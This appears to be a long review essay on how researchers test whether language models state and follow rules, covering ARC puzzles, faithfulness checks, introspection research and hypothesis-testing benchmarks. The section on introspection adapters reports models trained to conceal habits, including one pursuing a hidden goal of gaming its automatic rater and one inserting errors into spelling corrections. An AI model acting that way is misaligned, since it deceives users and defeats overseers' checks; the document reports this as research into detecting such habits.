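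| Model | ARC-AGI-1, grid | ARC-AGI-1, program | P-ARC, grid | P-ARC, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 45.0 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 64.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 31.0 | 14.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 17.0 | 10.0 |

The models usually did worse on programs than on grids, especially on the new tasks, which they can't have seen in training. The comparison is stricter for programs, though, because a program has to be right about 300 times and a grid only once. Of GPT-5.4's 800 programs for ARC-AGI-1, 639 reproduced the original examples and the test grid, and about 589 of those also passed the wider check. So only about 50 programs solved the original puzzle but failed on further cases.

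That is 8% of the 639, much less than o3's 27%, though the two figures measure different things. A program that relies on an unintended idea still passes if it produces the right grids, but the ConceptARC markers would have classed it as unintended.

The researchers also asked the models to use the rule in other ways, such as inventing a new example of it. When GPT-5.4 had written a program that solved the original puzzle, it still gave an invalid new example 18% of the time (113 of 639). Beger and colleagues conclude that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. They point out that a model's program and its response to another request agreed only 21% of the time when the program was right and the response was wrong. That figure was bound to be low, since a right program can hardly agree with a wrong response. The 18% is more informative, but it may still overstate the inconsistency.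 Each request began a new conversation, so GPT-5.4 may have found the rule in one and missed it in the other.

In a smaller experiment, the ConceptARC team looked for signs that newer models rely on colour numbers, as Gemini's sorting rule had. They replaced the digits in ARC grids with symbols such as "?" and "@", which leaves every puzzle the same but removes the order of the colours. Over two runs, GPT-5.2's scores fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67% on ARC-AGI-1, and from about 23% to 17% and 13% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suggest that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model to the usual digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. Comparing the model's rules in both versions would help to separate the two explanations.

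The latest models' high scores on ARC-AGI-2 don't involve stating a rule, so they can't show whether the gap has closed.

### Acting on a rule in HERO'S JOURNEY

In HERO'S JOURNEY, the player has to find a rule from accounts of earlier adventurers and then act on it. Zheng and colleagues scored the actions and the stated rule separately. The score for actions is the share of games the player wins, multiplied by the average efficiency of those wins. If a player trying every option in turn would need up to *n* attempts, and this player wins on attempt *t*, then:

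efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With five possible weapon sizes, a win on the first attempt has an efficiency of 1, a win on the third about 0.17, and a win on the fifth 0. The paper gives 0.42 for the third attempt, which doesn't follow from its formula. The second measure is the judge model's score for the stated rule, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

Averaged over eight tasks, people beat the strongest of six models, GPT-OSS-120B, by 13 percentage points on actions and 30 on rules. The order differed on some tasks. In one, a guardian's class determined the weapon's size and the guardian's role determined its colour. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than people on actions (0.93 to 0.75) but lower on stating the rule (0.60 to 0.79). Some people understood the rule but wasted attempts by mistyping names or going to the wrong place. Here too, someone who tested only actions would have wrongly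 concluded that the model was better at finding the rule.

The human scores come from only seven people, two of them linguists, who each played one version of each task. One person can change the average on a task by 14 points, and Zheng and colleagues call the human baseline indicative, not definitive. The models were limited to 512 tokens per response, or a few hundred words, which leaves little room for reasoning.

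Across the 48 combinations of model and task, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For people, it was 0.85. The models' correlation was only 0.36 on tasks where the rule concerned which steps to take rather than which weapon to buy. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) found a closer connection in models that work with images, where those that stated more accurate rules consistently answered more accurately.

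Models' scores for stating rules and for answering cases can be highly correlated even when the gap between them is large. If every model scored 30 points higher on answers than on rules, the correlation would be perfect. Stronger models also tend to be better at most things, so both scores can rise together even if the models never use the rules they state.

Several models chose actions fairly well but got almost no credit for the rules they stated. In the task where chirurgeons always require a "great" weapon, Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.60 on actions and 0.00 on rules. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models were copying weapons from the accounts. To estimate how well copying could work, they calculated the chance of winning by picking at random from the weapons mentioned there. If the accounts mention two weapons and one is right, the chance is one half. It falls as further accounts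 add weapons, even though these accounts also make the rule easier to find.

In one task, the guardian's class determines whether its role sets the weapon's size or its colour. The researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B different numbers of accounts, and both models' scores followed the chance of copying a correct answer from the accounts by luck. The scores peaked while the accounts did not yet determine the rule and then declined, whereas a player working out the rule should have improved with more accounts.

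### Whether enough answers make the rule unnecessary

Moskvichev and colleagues built ConceptARC on the idea that a tester can establish understanding from answers alone. They argue that one correct grid proves little, because the system may have used a shortcut. Solving many puzzles that use the same concept in different ways, at different levels of abstraction, is strong evidence that the system has grasped the concept, because no single shortcut is likely to work on all of them.

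Judging a system by its answers doesn't require anyone to mark explanations, and it doesn't penalise a system that understands a rule but explains it badly. It also works on systems that can't explain anything. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, VARC, an 18-million-parameter network that produces only grids. VARC solved every test grid in 2% of the tasks after training on three examples of each task, and in 58% after training on 24. Its answers show that it generalised better with more examples, which asking it for a rule could not have shown.

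Their dataset, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 new tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids. Because a program generates each task, adding test grids takes almost no effort. The researchers reviewed every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples. They tested only models whose weights are public, so the results don't cover the strongest commercial models. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the grids right on average. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93.21% of the tasks but all ten on only 23.17%.

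If Qwen3.5-27B had an independent 63.48% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right on about 1% of the tasks (0.6348<sup>10</sup>). The actual figure is over 20 times higher, which suggests that on some tasks it had found a rule that worked on all ten grids. On many others, it had something that worked only some of the time.

The answers alone don't show why a model scored low. A model could learn the right rule for every task but misapply it on one grid in ten. It would then solve all ten grids on only 35% of the tasks (0.9<sup>10</sup>). Another model could get the same score by using a wrong rule that agrees with the target on 90% of grids. Mondorf and colleagues interpret the low scores as a failure to apply rules consistently, but their test can't distinguish this from consistently applying the wrong rule, though reading the stated rules probably could.

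A high score on ten grids is more informative. A shortcut that agrees with the target rule on half of all grids has about one chance in a thousand of passing all ten. But a shortcut that agrees on 99% of grids has about a 90% chance of passing, and the tester won't discover it until it fails on a grid.

An experiment from PotARCin shows that a model's rule can be more dependable than its answers. Beger and colleagues chose 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had written a correct program and passed four other tests, such as spotting invalid examples. They then repeated all the tests with new material. None of the 20 programs failed, even on up to 10,000 further cases. But on 15 of the tasks, GPT-5.4 failed at least one of the other tests over ten repetitions. Someone looking only at those failures might have concluded that it didn't know the rules.

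The same researchers compared one round of five different tests with five rounds of a single test. The five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for the repeated test. Most of that advantage depends on the request to invent a new example. Without that request, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%.

Testers have good reason not to rely on answers when they want to know why a system fails or how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. When they only need to know how often it succeeds on a familiar kind of problem, many varied answers measure this directly, and a stated rule adds little.

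### Whether "intended" just means "human"

Another difficulty with the ConceptARC study is that its "intended" rules are largely human ones, because its designers chose concepts that come naturally to people. If the markers had accepted every rule that fit the examples, only 6.3% of o3's right grids would have had a bad rule, compared with 4.1% for people, or 5.0% without the unclassified rules. Almost all of the difference between o3 and people therefore comes from rules that the markers considered correct but unintended.

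People might also have used such rules if they had been given the same input as the models. The participants looked at coloured pictures, in which shapes stand out at once. The models received rows of digits, which make it easy to sort colours by number but hard to recognise a triangle.

Beger and colleagues reply that they count unintended rules as different from the abstractions the puzzles were designed to test, not as wrong. They accept that an unfamiliar way of reasoning can be an advantage, for instance in finding patterns in protein sequences. But they argue that a system needs human concepts to generalise as people expect and to explain itself to them. They concede that nobody has tested people on the digits. But they dispute the claim that scoring well on those digits shows that a model reasons like people, and a model that scores well by sorting colour codes is a counterexample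 however people would have behaved.

That answers the second objection better than the first, since a rule can differ from ours and still generalise well. In the study's text tasks, o3 drew the right grid 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fit the examples. For Gemini, the figures were 95% and 54%. The unintended rules often gave different results on a new grid, so they were not just the intended rules in unfamiliar words.

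This doesn't prove that the intended rules were better, because the designers used them to decide which grids were right. A system that found a reasonable alternative would also have its grid marked wrong. Unintended rules may also have been more common on difficult puzzles. In the text versions of the puzzles about overlapping shapes, 71% of the models' rules that fit the examples were unintended, compared with about 30% on average across the concepts.

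In one of those puzzles, the target depended on which shape lay at the bottom of a stack. Claude instead looked for the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest box around them. Shapes at the bottom are partly hidden, so they often have a low density. Claude's rule fit all the examples and would have given the right grid for all three test inputs, so no score on that puzzle could have exposed the error. A designer who has read the rule can draw a stack whose bottom shape has the highest density and see which shape Claude picks.

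## Finding out whether the system used the rule it states

The stack with a dense bottom shape would test whether Claude's density rule is *faithful*, meaning that it describes what produced Claude's answers. If Claude picked the least dense shape, that would be evidence that it had used its rule. If it picked the bottom shape, it had probably used something else.

Whether a stated rule is faithful (the system used it) is separate from whether it is correct (it matches the target rule). Suppose two systems in the list puzzle both always pick the first number. One states "take the first number", which is faithful but wrong. The other states "take the largest number", which is correct but unfaithful. Their answers are the same on every list, but a marker who compared their stated rules with the target would prefer the second system, which misdescribes how it picks.

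When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 what makes an object "wudsy", it often gave rules that were wrong but that it apparently used. GPT-4 saw labelled objects, stated a rule, and then labelled the next set. The researchers converted the rules to code, and the code gave the same labels as GPT-4 about 96% of the time. But by the end, GPT-4 had found the correct rule in only 44% of the puzzles whose rules used just "and", "or" and "not". In one of them, the correct rule was "circle and blue" and GPT-4's rule was "large and blue".

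GPT-4 wrote each rule just before its labels, so it may have followed the rule it had just written. On the last quarter of the objects in these puzzles, its accuracy was 98.7% when it only had to label them and 93.4% when it also had to state a rule, so asking for a rule may have changed how it labeled them. A tester who wants to know how a system normally answers should collect the answers and the stated rule in separate conversations, but the system may then find the rule in only one of them, as GPT-5.4 may have done.

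### Testing the stated rule against a rival

Suppose that a system has seen sentences labelled "yes" or "no", and states the rule "contains the word *lizard*". The tester suspects that it is really using the rule "mentions an animal", which fits the same sentences. The basic test has four steps:

1. Write down the stated rule and the rival.
2. Write new cases on which they give different answers, some with "yes" under the stated rule and some with "yes" under the rival.
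3. Ask the system to label the new cases, without mentioning either rule.
4. Count how many of the labels each rule predicts.

The counts in this table are invented. There are 20 sentences of each kind.

| Example | Stated rule | Rival | System says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lizard slept on the wall." | yes | yes | 20 of 20 |
| "The kettle is on the shelf." | no | no | 0 of 20 |
| "The horse slept by the wall." | no | yes | 18 of 20 |
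| "The password is lizard." | yes | no | 3 of 20 |

On the 40 sentences where the rules disagree, the rival predicts 35 of the system's labels (18 + 17) and the stated rule predicts the other 5 (2 + 3), so the system is mostly following the rival. The test needs both the horse and the password sentences, because a system that said "yes" to any animal and to the word "lizard" would give the answers the rival predicts on the horse sentences.

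The other 40 sentences fit both rules, so they don't show which one the system used. If a test had 95 sentences like those and only five on which the rules disagreed, this system's labels would match its stated rule about 96% of the time, even though it hardly used that rule. GPT-4's 96% has this weakness, and so does the match of over 90% between rules and grids that Beger and colleagues found in ConceptARC. Both figures would be more convincing if they came only from cases that separate the stated rule from a likely rival.

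The tester should also give the system the stated rule and ask it to apply that rule to the same sentences. If the system still answers "yes" for the sentences about horses, it may be bad at applying the rule, so its earlier labels are weaker evidence that it was using a different one.

Another approach is to read a model's reasoning and judge whether it acknowledges what influenced the answer, but the result depends heavily on the judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three automatic graders rated 70%, 74% and 83% of the same 10,276 cases faithful. Counting labels leaves less room for such differences, although someone still has to work out what the stated rule predicts.

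### When an apple is red

Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, tested whether five models and 173 people followed rules they had stated for themselves. The researchers asked them how much of an object must be a certain colour before it counts as that colour. They also showed them line drawings of objects with anything from none to all of the object coloured in, and asked what colour each object was. Under a threshold of 50%, an apple that is 20% red should count as white. The obvious rival rule is that apples are red, which would make the same apple count as red.

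GPT-5-mini broke its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a typical colour. Four of the five models gave the typical colour in 15% to 25% of cases even when the drawing had no colour at all. The models followed their thresholds more closely for plain shapes, which have no typical colour. GPT-5-mini was good at estimating how much of a drawing was coloured, so misreading the picture doesn't explain its failures. Defaulting to an object's typical colour doesn't explain all of them either, because models also broke their rules more often for objects in the wrong colour, such as a partly blue strawberry.

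Participants stated an average threshold of 60% when asked before the drawings and 52% when asked afterwards. In practice, they switched at about 33% and 26%. Nemitz and colleagues still describe the participants as faithful, because they applied these lower thresholds consistently and because people tend to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured. But the cited overestimates are only 10% to 20%, too small to make 33% look like 60%. It seems fairer to say that participants described the right kind of rule but gave the wrong number.

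### An early test with GPT-3 and GPT-4

The lizard rule comes from ArticulateRules, a dataset of simple rules about short strings of words. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) used it to test models that are long out of date. In the classification task, a model sees labelled strings of five words and labels a new one. In the articulation tasks, the model either picks the rule from two options or states it in its own words.

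The dataset has 15 ways of altering strings to distinguish a rule from its alternatives. Replacing "cat" with the Spanish "gato" tests whether the rule depends on the word or its meaning, and replacing "paris" with "parisian" tests whether it depends on the whole word or the letters in it.

The researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-3, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. After training on ordinary and altered strings, it labelled more than 90% of both correctly for ten rules. But when it had to state those rules in its own words, it failed in all 200 attempts. The researchers then trained it on correct statements of nine of the rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still never correctly stated seven of the ten.

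GPT-4, without fine-tuning, stated the right rule 72% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3. These figures cover only the three rules each model classified best. GPT-4 had also been trained to follow instructions, unlike the original GPT-3, so the gap may partly reflect how well each model understood the request.

Even perfect labels wouldn't prove that a model was using the lizard rule rather than a similar one, as with addition and quus. Sherburn and colleagues therefore call a statement faithful if it predicts the model's labels on a wide range of cases. Testing answers can't establish much more than that. For example, multiplying a number by two and adding it to itself always give the same result, so answers alone can't show which of the two a system did.

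### Answers that the stated rule cannot explain

Answers alone can sometimes show that a stated rule is unfaithful. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published results for four models from 2024 and early 2025 that had to learn rules about attributes with low, medium and high levels from 100 or 200 examples, enough to single out one rule. The models labelled new cases with 67% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model and the type of rule. Applying their stated rules to the same cases gave only 50% to 63% accuracy, and guessing would have given 50%.

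The stated rules gave wrong labels for 32% to 39% of the cases that the models had got right, so those rules can't fully explain the models' answers. The models did much better when the researchers gave them the target rule, so being bad at applying rules doesn't explain the gap. The experiment doesn't show what produced the answers. The models may have applied part of the target rule or compared each case with similar examples. Liu and colleagues looked only at inputs and outputs, and left the models' internal computations to future work.

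They also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training it only to state rules raised its share of correct rules from 0% to 96%, but its accuracy on direct answers fell from 64% to 50%. Training it on both tasks raised the scores to 97% for rules and 98% for direct answers. Fine-tuning on one task can therefore make a model worse at the other, and GPT-3's failure to state rules may have been partly a side effect of its training on labels.

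### Rules learned in training

If the examples are still in the prompt when a system states its rule, it can work out a new rule from them that it didn't use for its answers. Doing this is harder when the system learned from the examples in training and can no longer see them.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with code names such as City 50337. One of these places was Paris, but the training data never identified it. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model had to combine many distances to locate the place. When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time.

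The other tasks also hid a rule or fact in many separate examples. In one, the models saw single inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names. They could then write definitions of most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complex ones. In another, they saw individual coin flips and had to judge how biased the coin was. They were often wrong, but models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time gave more weight to "0.8" than models trained on a 70% coin. The researchers could use this difference to tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had seen.

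Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt worked less well than training on them, at least when the models couldn't write out their reasoning. So the fine-tuned models had probably learned the hidden facts in training, and weren't working them out from remembered examples when questioned. But that doesn't prove they used those facts in their original task. If a model used the fact that City 50337 was Paris to estimate distances, it should be able to estimate distances to nearby cities too, but the models did worse on cities within 2,000 kilometres. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble giving distances shorter than any in their training, which could happen even if they knew the city was Paris.

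According to Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour for *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), and the models could then report which tendency they had. The training examples never described the tendency, and the prompt gave no clue to it. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to take risks may also have taught it to call itself risk-seeking, even if it cannot examine its own choices.

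Plunkett and colleagues asked for more detailed reports from GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned on choices by 100 imaginary agents. One agent, named Macbeth, chose between condos using randomly assigned weights for five features, such as ceiling height. The weights never appeared in the training data. The researchers used the model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each feature. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54. After the researchers trained the model on correct reports for half of the agents, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74.

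A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so they were informative but not precise. For the original GPT-4o, which hadn't learned the preferences, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense about condos explains little of the result.

Comparing a model with an outsider in this way is a useful check on any self-report. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. But *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's description of itself predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. These descriptions may come from a general picture of AI assistants that models learn from text about how assistants behave. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions but also changed the behaviour, so a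 prediction could be accurate only for the model before fine-tuning.

### Training models to report what they learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built a tool that can make many models describe what they have learned. They made hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known habit, such as adding errors when a user asked it to correct spelling. They then trained one *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, that made each version describe its own habit. When they tried the adapter on 56 new models trained to conceal their habits, it produced a correct description at least some of the time for 50 of them.

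The adapter also produces many false reports, often of habits from its own training examples. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that its rate of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the habit and how the model had learned it. When the rate was near zero, over 95% of its reports described habits that the model didn't have. They instead train a separate adapter for each model. This method detected all seven hidden habits they tested, with about half as many false reports, but it requires access to the model's fine-tuning data.

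Even correct reports may miss the general rule. One of the models that Shenoy and colleagues tested had learned dozens of habits that served one hidden goal, getting high scores from the automatic system that rated its responses. With the adapter, it described 16 of 52 habits but never mentioned the goal. A list of habits has some use for someone checking the model's safety, but it gives examples of the rule the model learned without stating the rule.

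Training can also make a rule harder to state. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to avoid five ingredients, including garlic and butter. The share of its ingredient lists without any of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal then asked the model which ingredients a traditional chef would use that it would avoid. Before training, the model named an average of 0.48 of the five. Afterwards, the average was 0.16 or 0.07, depending on the training method.

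The rule may explain this result, because a model that has learned not to write "garlic" is unlikely to write "I avoid garlic". The trained models also became much less likely to mention these ingredients when Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use.

When Agarwal instead asked which ingredients the model would personally use, its replies correctly predicted 88% of the time whether it would use each one. Predicting from how often it avoided each ingredient would have been right 77% of the time. Agarwal concludes that the model could still access the rule but couldn't list its contents on request. But listing the ingredients it would use is almost the same task as writing the recipe, so the better score may show only that the model behaves consistently, not that it can report a rule.

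### Evidence from inside the model

*Activations* are the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes a prompt. Researchers can use the activations for a few examples of a task to extract a *function vector*, which represents that task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that adding this vector to the activations for another prompt can make the model perform the task without any examples. This is causal evidence that the vector represents the task, because changing the activations changes the model's behaviour.

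In principle, a tester could extract a vector from the lizard examples, add it to a prompt without examples, and check whether the model outputs "yes" for the horses or the passwords. The results would help show which rule the vector carries, and the tester could compare that rule with the one the model states.

A model may also have an internal circuit for a rule before it can reliably use the rule. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studied abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. The researchers found the same circuit after one example, when the model was right 17% of the time, as after ten, when it was right 99% of the time. Artificially strengthening the signal to the circuit raised accuracy to 88%, so the circuit already worked but had been receiving too weak a signal.

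Other researchers try to read a model's intermediate steps from its activations and compare them with its explanation. In one example from *NeuroFaith* (2025), the model had to identify a musician on the way to its answer. Its explanation named Sam Cooke, but the researchers found no sign of Cooke in the activations they decoded. They found Louis Armstrong, the correct musician. This is good evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't show that the model used Armstrong, because information can be present in a network without affecting the output. The model's final answer was also wrong.

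### People who cannot state what they have learned

In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber reported that people could learn to follow rules they couldn't state. Participants studied strings of letters without knowing that the strings followed an *artificial grammar*, a set of rules about which letters could follow which. They then sorted new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. According to *Concurrent visual sequence learning*, people usually do better than chance at this but can't explain the rules. In a later experiment with only ten people, quoted in the survey *Unconscious knowledge*, participants got 65% right, compared with 50% by chance, even when they said they were literally guessing.

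Reber concluded that people had learned the grammar unconsciously, but critics reply that people may never have learned it. *Chunking or not chunking?* describes several experiments in which people seemed to rely on remembered fragments. For example, the string NVJTVJ contains the pairs NV, VJ, JT and TV, and someone who has often seen VJ may accept a new string because it contains VJ. *Cross-situational word learning is both implicit and strategic* cites modelling work suggesting that overall similarity to remembered strings is enough to produce people's judgments of new ones.

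The dispute is hard to settle with Reber's kind of grammar because, as *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* explains, the permitted fragments capture most of its structure. Judging by the grammar rarely gives a different answer from judging by the fragments, so neither side can run the basic test properly. If the critics are right, a participant who says "I looked for VJ" has accurately stated the rule they used, but an experimenter expecting the grammar would mark the answer as a failure.

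Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often give false explanations of their own behaviour. In one study, shoppers asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them. In other studies, people's explanations resembled outsiders' guesses, which suggests that both came from general beliefs about why people do things. *Strangers to Themselves* offers a similar explanation for language models.

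Critics questioned how much these studies show. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that participants could not have observed many of the effects, because only a researcher comparing groups could see them. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report thoughts as they have them, even if they are poor at giving reasons afterwards. Plunkett and colleagues cite recent evidence that people can sometimes explain their decisions accurately.

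### When a system states no rule

A missing or vague statement therefore doesn't show that a system has no rule. Its training may have discouraged the words needed to state the rule, or the question may have been unsuitable. When GPT-3 only had to choose between two statements, it did better than chance on about half of its ten rules, though it couldn't write any of them. A tester who gets no rule from an open question should try other kinds of question, such as a choice between several rules.

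If these fail too, the tester can write down some plausible rules and see which one predicts the system's answers on cases where the rules disagree. If a system says "no" to all the horses and "yes" to all the passwords but never mentions the word "lizard", it deserves no credit for stating the rule, but the tester shouldn't conclude that it didn't learn the rule.

The claim that a system knows a rule but can't state it needs evidence, because the system may just be relying on similar examples or remembered fragments. Whether it knows the rule hardly matters to someone who needs to inspect the rule before relying on it, or pass it on to another system, because they can't do either until the rule is in words, code or logic.

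## Testing systems that choose their own cases

If a system can't tell whether the rule in the list puzzle is "take the first number" or "take the largest number", it could find out by trying a list of its own. The list 4, 9, 6, 1 would work, because the two rules give different answers for it, but 8, 3, 7 would not. When a test lets a system choose its cases, the score also reflects how well the system looks for evidence.

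When a system chooses its own cases, a wrong rule is harder to interpret, because the system may have misread good evidence or failed to collect it. The designer can distinguish these by checking which of the allowed rules fit the cases the system tried. If only the target rule fits, the system had enough evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. If several rules fit, it stopped too early or tried unhelpful cases, and even a correct answer would have been partly luck. The designer can also give the same cases to a second system, which then has to find the rule without choosing any cases itself.

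### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Many of these tests are based on an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants learned that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set fit. When they felt sure of the rule, they stated it. A game might go like this:

| Player's current guess | Set tried | What the guess predicts | Reply |
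|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers going up by two | 8-10-12 | fits | fits |
| Even numbers going up by two | 1-2-3 | doesn't fit | fits |
| Numbers going up by equal steps | 1-2-10 | doesn't fit | fits |
| Numbers going up | 3-2-1 | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |

Wason's rule was any increasing sequence, so the last guess is correct. Trying 8-10-12 couldn't show the player that the first guess was too narrow, because even numbers going up by two always increase. The player could have tried many more such sets and become more confident each time. Trying 1-2-3 refuted the first guess at once, because it fit Wason's rule but wasn't a set of even numbers going up by two.

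*Numberwang*, a later experiment with language models, reports that only about 20% of Wason's participants found the rule. Psychologists called the habit of trying only sets like 8-10-12 *confirmation bias* and traditionally considered it irrational.

### When a test can refute a guess

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha gave a more careful analysis in 1987. A *positive test* tries a case that fits the current guess, and a *negative test* tries one that doesn't. Whether either test can refute a wrong guess depends on how the guess relates to the target rule. In this table, the target rule is again "any increasing sequence."

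| Guess compared with target | Example of a guess | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Numbers going up | None | None |
| Narrower | Even numbers going up by two | None | 1-2-3, which fits |
| Broader | Three different numbers | 3-2-1, which doesn't fit | None |
| Partly overlapping | Three even numbers | 6-4-2, which doesn't fit | 1-2-3, which fits |
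| No overlap | Numbers going down | 3-2-1, which doesn't fit | 1-2-3, which fits |

A player who remembers that 2-4-6 fits would never make the last guess. Even the right kind of test can be uninformative. If the guess is "even numbers going up by two", the negative test 3-2-1 gets the reply "doesn't fit", as the player would expect from that guess.

Positive testing is therefore a poor strategy in Wason's task because 2-4-6 suggests a guess that is too narrow. Suppose instead that the target is "odd numbers going up" and the player first sees 3-11-27. A natural guess is "numbers going up", which is too broad. The positive test 4-8-10 refutes it, while no negative test can. A designer who uses only games like Wason's will reward a system that runs negative tests out of habit. Including both kinds of game would show whether the system can choose the right test for each.

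### FALSIFYBENCH

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with categories of things, partly because language models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task. On each turn, the player either states a hypothesis and proposes three items to test it, or makes a formal guess at the rule. A wrong guess doesn't end the game, which lasts up to 20 turns. In one game, the player learns that a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier fit the rule. All three are vertebrates, but the rule is "animals". A player whose hypothesis is "vertebrates" can discover that it is too narrow by proposing a spider, a crab and a worm, but not by proposing three more mammals.

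The researchers tested 12 models on 100 games. The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of them, and GPT-OSS-120B found it in 68%. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to produce many intermediate steps before answering. The best model without this training, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%.

Across twelve models, those that ran a larger share of positive tests found fewer rules (rank correlation −0.78). Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests but 66% to 82% of those run by models without reasoning training. The sample is small, and stronger models might both choose better tests and draw better conclusions from them. Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared individual games, allowing for differences between models, and found that the odds of success were about 60 times higher in a game with only negative tests than in one with only positive tests.

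After refuting a wrong guess, a player still has to think of a better one. GPT-OSS-20B refuted wrong guesses on 59% of its test turns, the highest rate of any model, but GPT-5.2-Chat found more rules with a rate of 50%. Some of the models' hypotheses were about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one such hypothesis in 92% of the games it lost. Several models proposed them more often in lost games than in won ones, but lost games also tend to last longer, which gives a model more chances to propose one.

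Each model also judged its own games in separate calls, deciding which items fit the target and whether a guess was correct. A human annotator checked one test verdict and one guess verdict per game, and agreed with most models' verdicts 85% to 95% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.34 for Mistral-Small-24B's verdicts on guesses to 0.98 for GPT-5.2-Chat.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found no clear effect of referee errors on success, but their check was too limited to rule one out. If a referee is wrong on one verdict in ten, a game with 20 verdicts has about an 88% chance of containing at least one error, and checking only two verdicts will usually miss it. Many of the games they counted as free of errors probably contained some. Comparing models that refereed similarly gives better evidence. GLM-5 and GPT-5-Nano both had kappas between 0.72 and 0.81, but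 GLM-5 found the rule in 58% of games and GPT-5-Nano in 12%, so refereeing can't explain most of that difference. Using the same referee for every player would have avoided the problem.

### Number rules and invented physics

*Numberwang*, published on the forum LessWrong, found that earlier models did poorly. It tested 11 models in December 2024 on 10 rules about lists of whole numbers, such as "the list must contain an odd number of odd numbers". For each rule, a model saw three lists that fit. It could then propose five lists at a time, for up to 19 rounds, before stating its final hypothesis.

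On average, the models found 11% of the rules. Four found none, five found one, OpenAI's o1-preview found three and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four. Claude also judged the answers, with instructions to be fairly lenient, so its own score may be slightly too high. For about two rules per model, the game failed because the model kept responding in an invalid format. Leaving those games out would raise the average only to about 14%.

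The prompt told models to avoid confirmation bias and try to falsify their hypotheses, but they did so inconsistently. When a result contradicted a hypothesis, some models added a special case to it instead of abandoning it. This can make a hypothesis fit every list tried so far without bringing it closer to the target.

In a larger planned experiment, each model would investigate an invented world. The world might contain objects called zorples, each with a numerical "zibblosity" that doubles when someone "splorficates" the zorple. The model would choose experiments, and an automated assistant would run them and report the results. At the end, the model could be asked either to predict the results of new experiments or to write down all the equations. As with "wudsy" objects, the invented words keep the model from answering from memory. NewtonBench, a benchmark from 2025, uses altered versions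 of real physical laws for the same purpose and lets models experiment in simulations.

### Knowing when to stop

A player who chooses its own cases also has to decide when it has seen enough. FALSIFYBENCH barely penalises a hasty guess, but the card game Eleusis can be scored so that players lose points both for guessing too early and for waiting too long. In Eleusis, one player invents a secret rule about which cards are allowed, and the others try to find it by playing cards. If the rule is that colours must alternate, the ace of diamonds can follow the jack of spades, but the ten of clubs can't.

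Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, turned Eleusis into a test for a single player, with 26 rules and up to 30 turns. The score for a solved game is:

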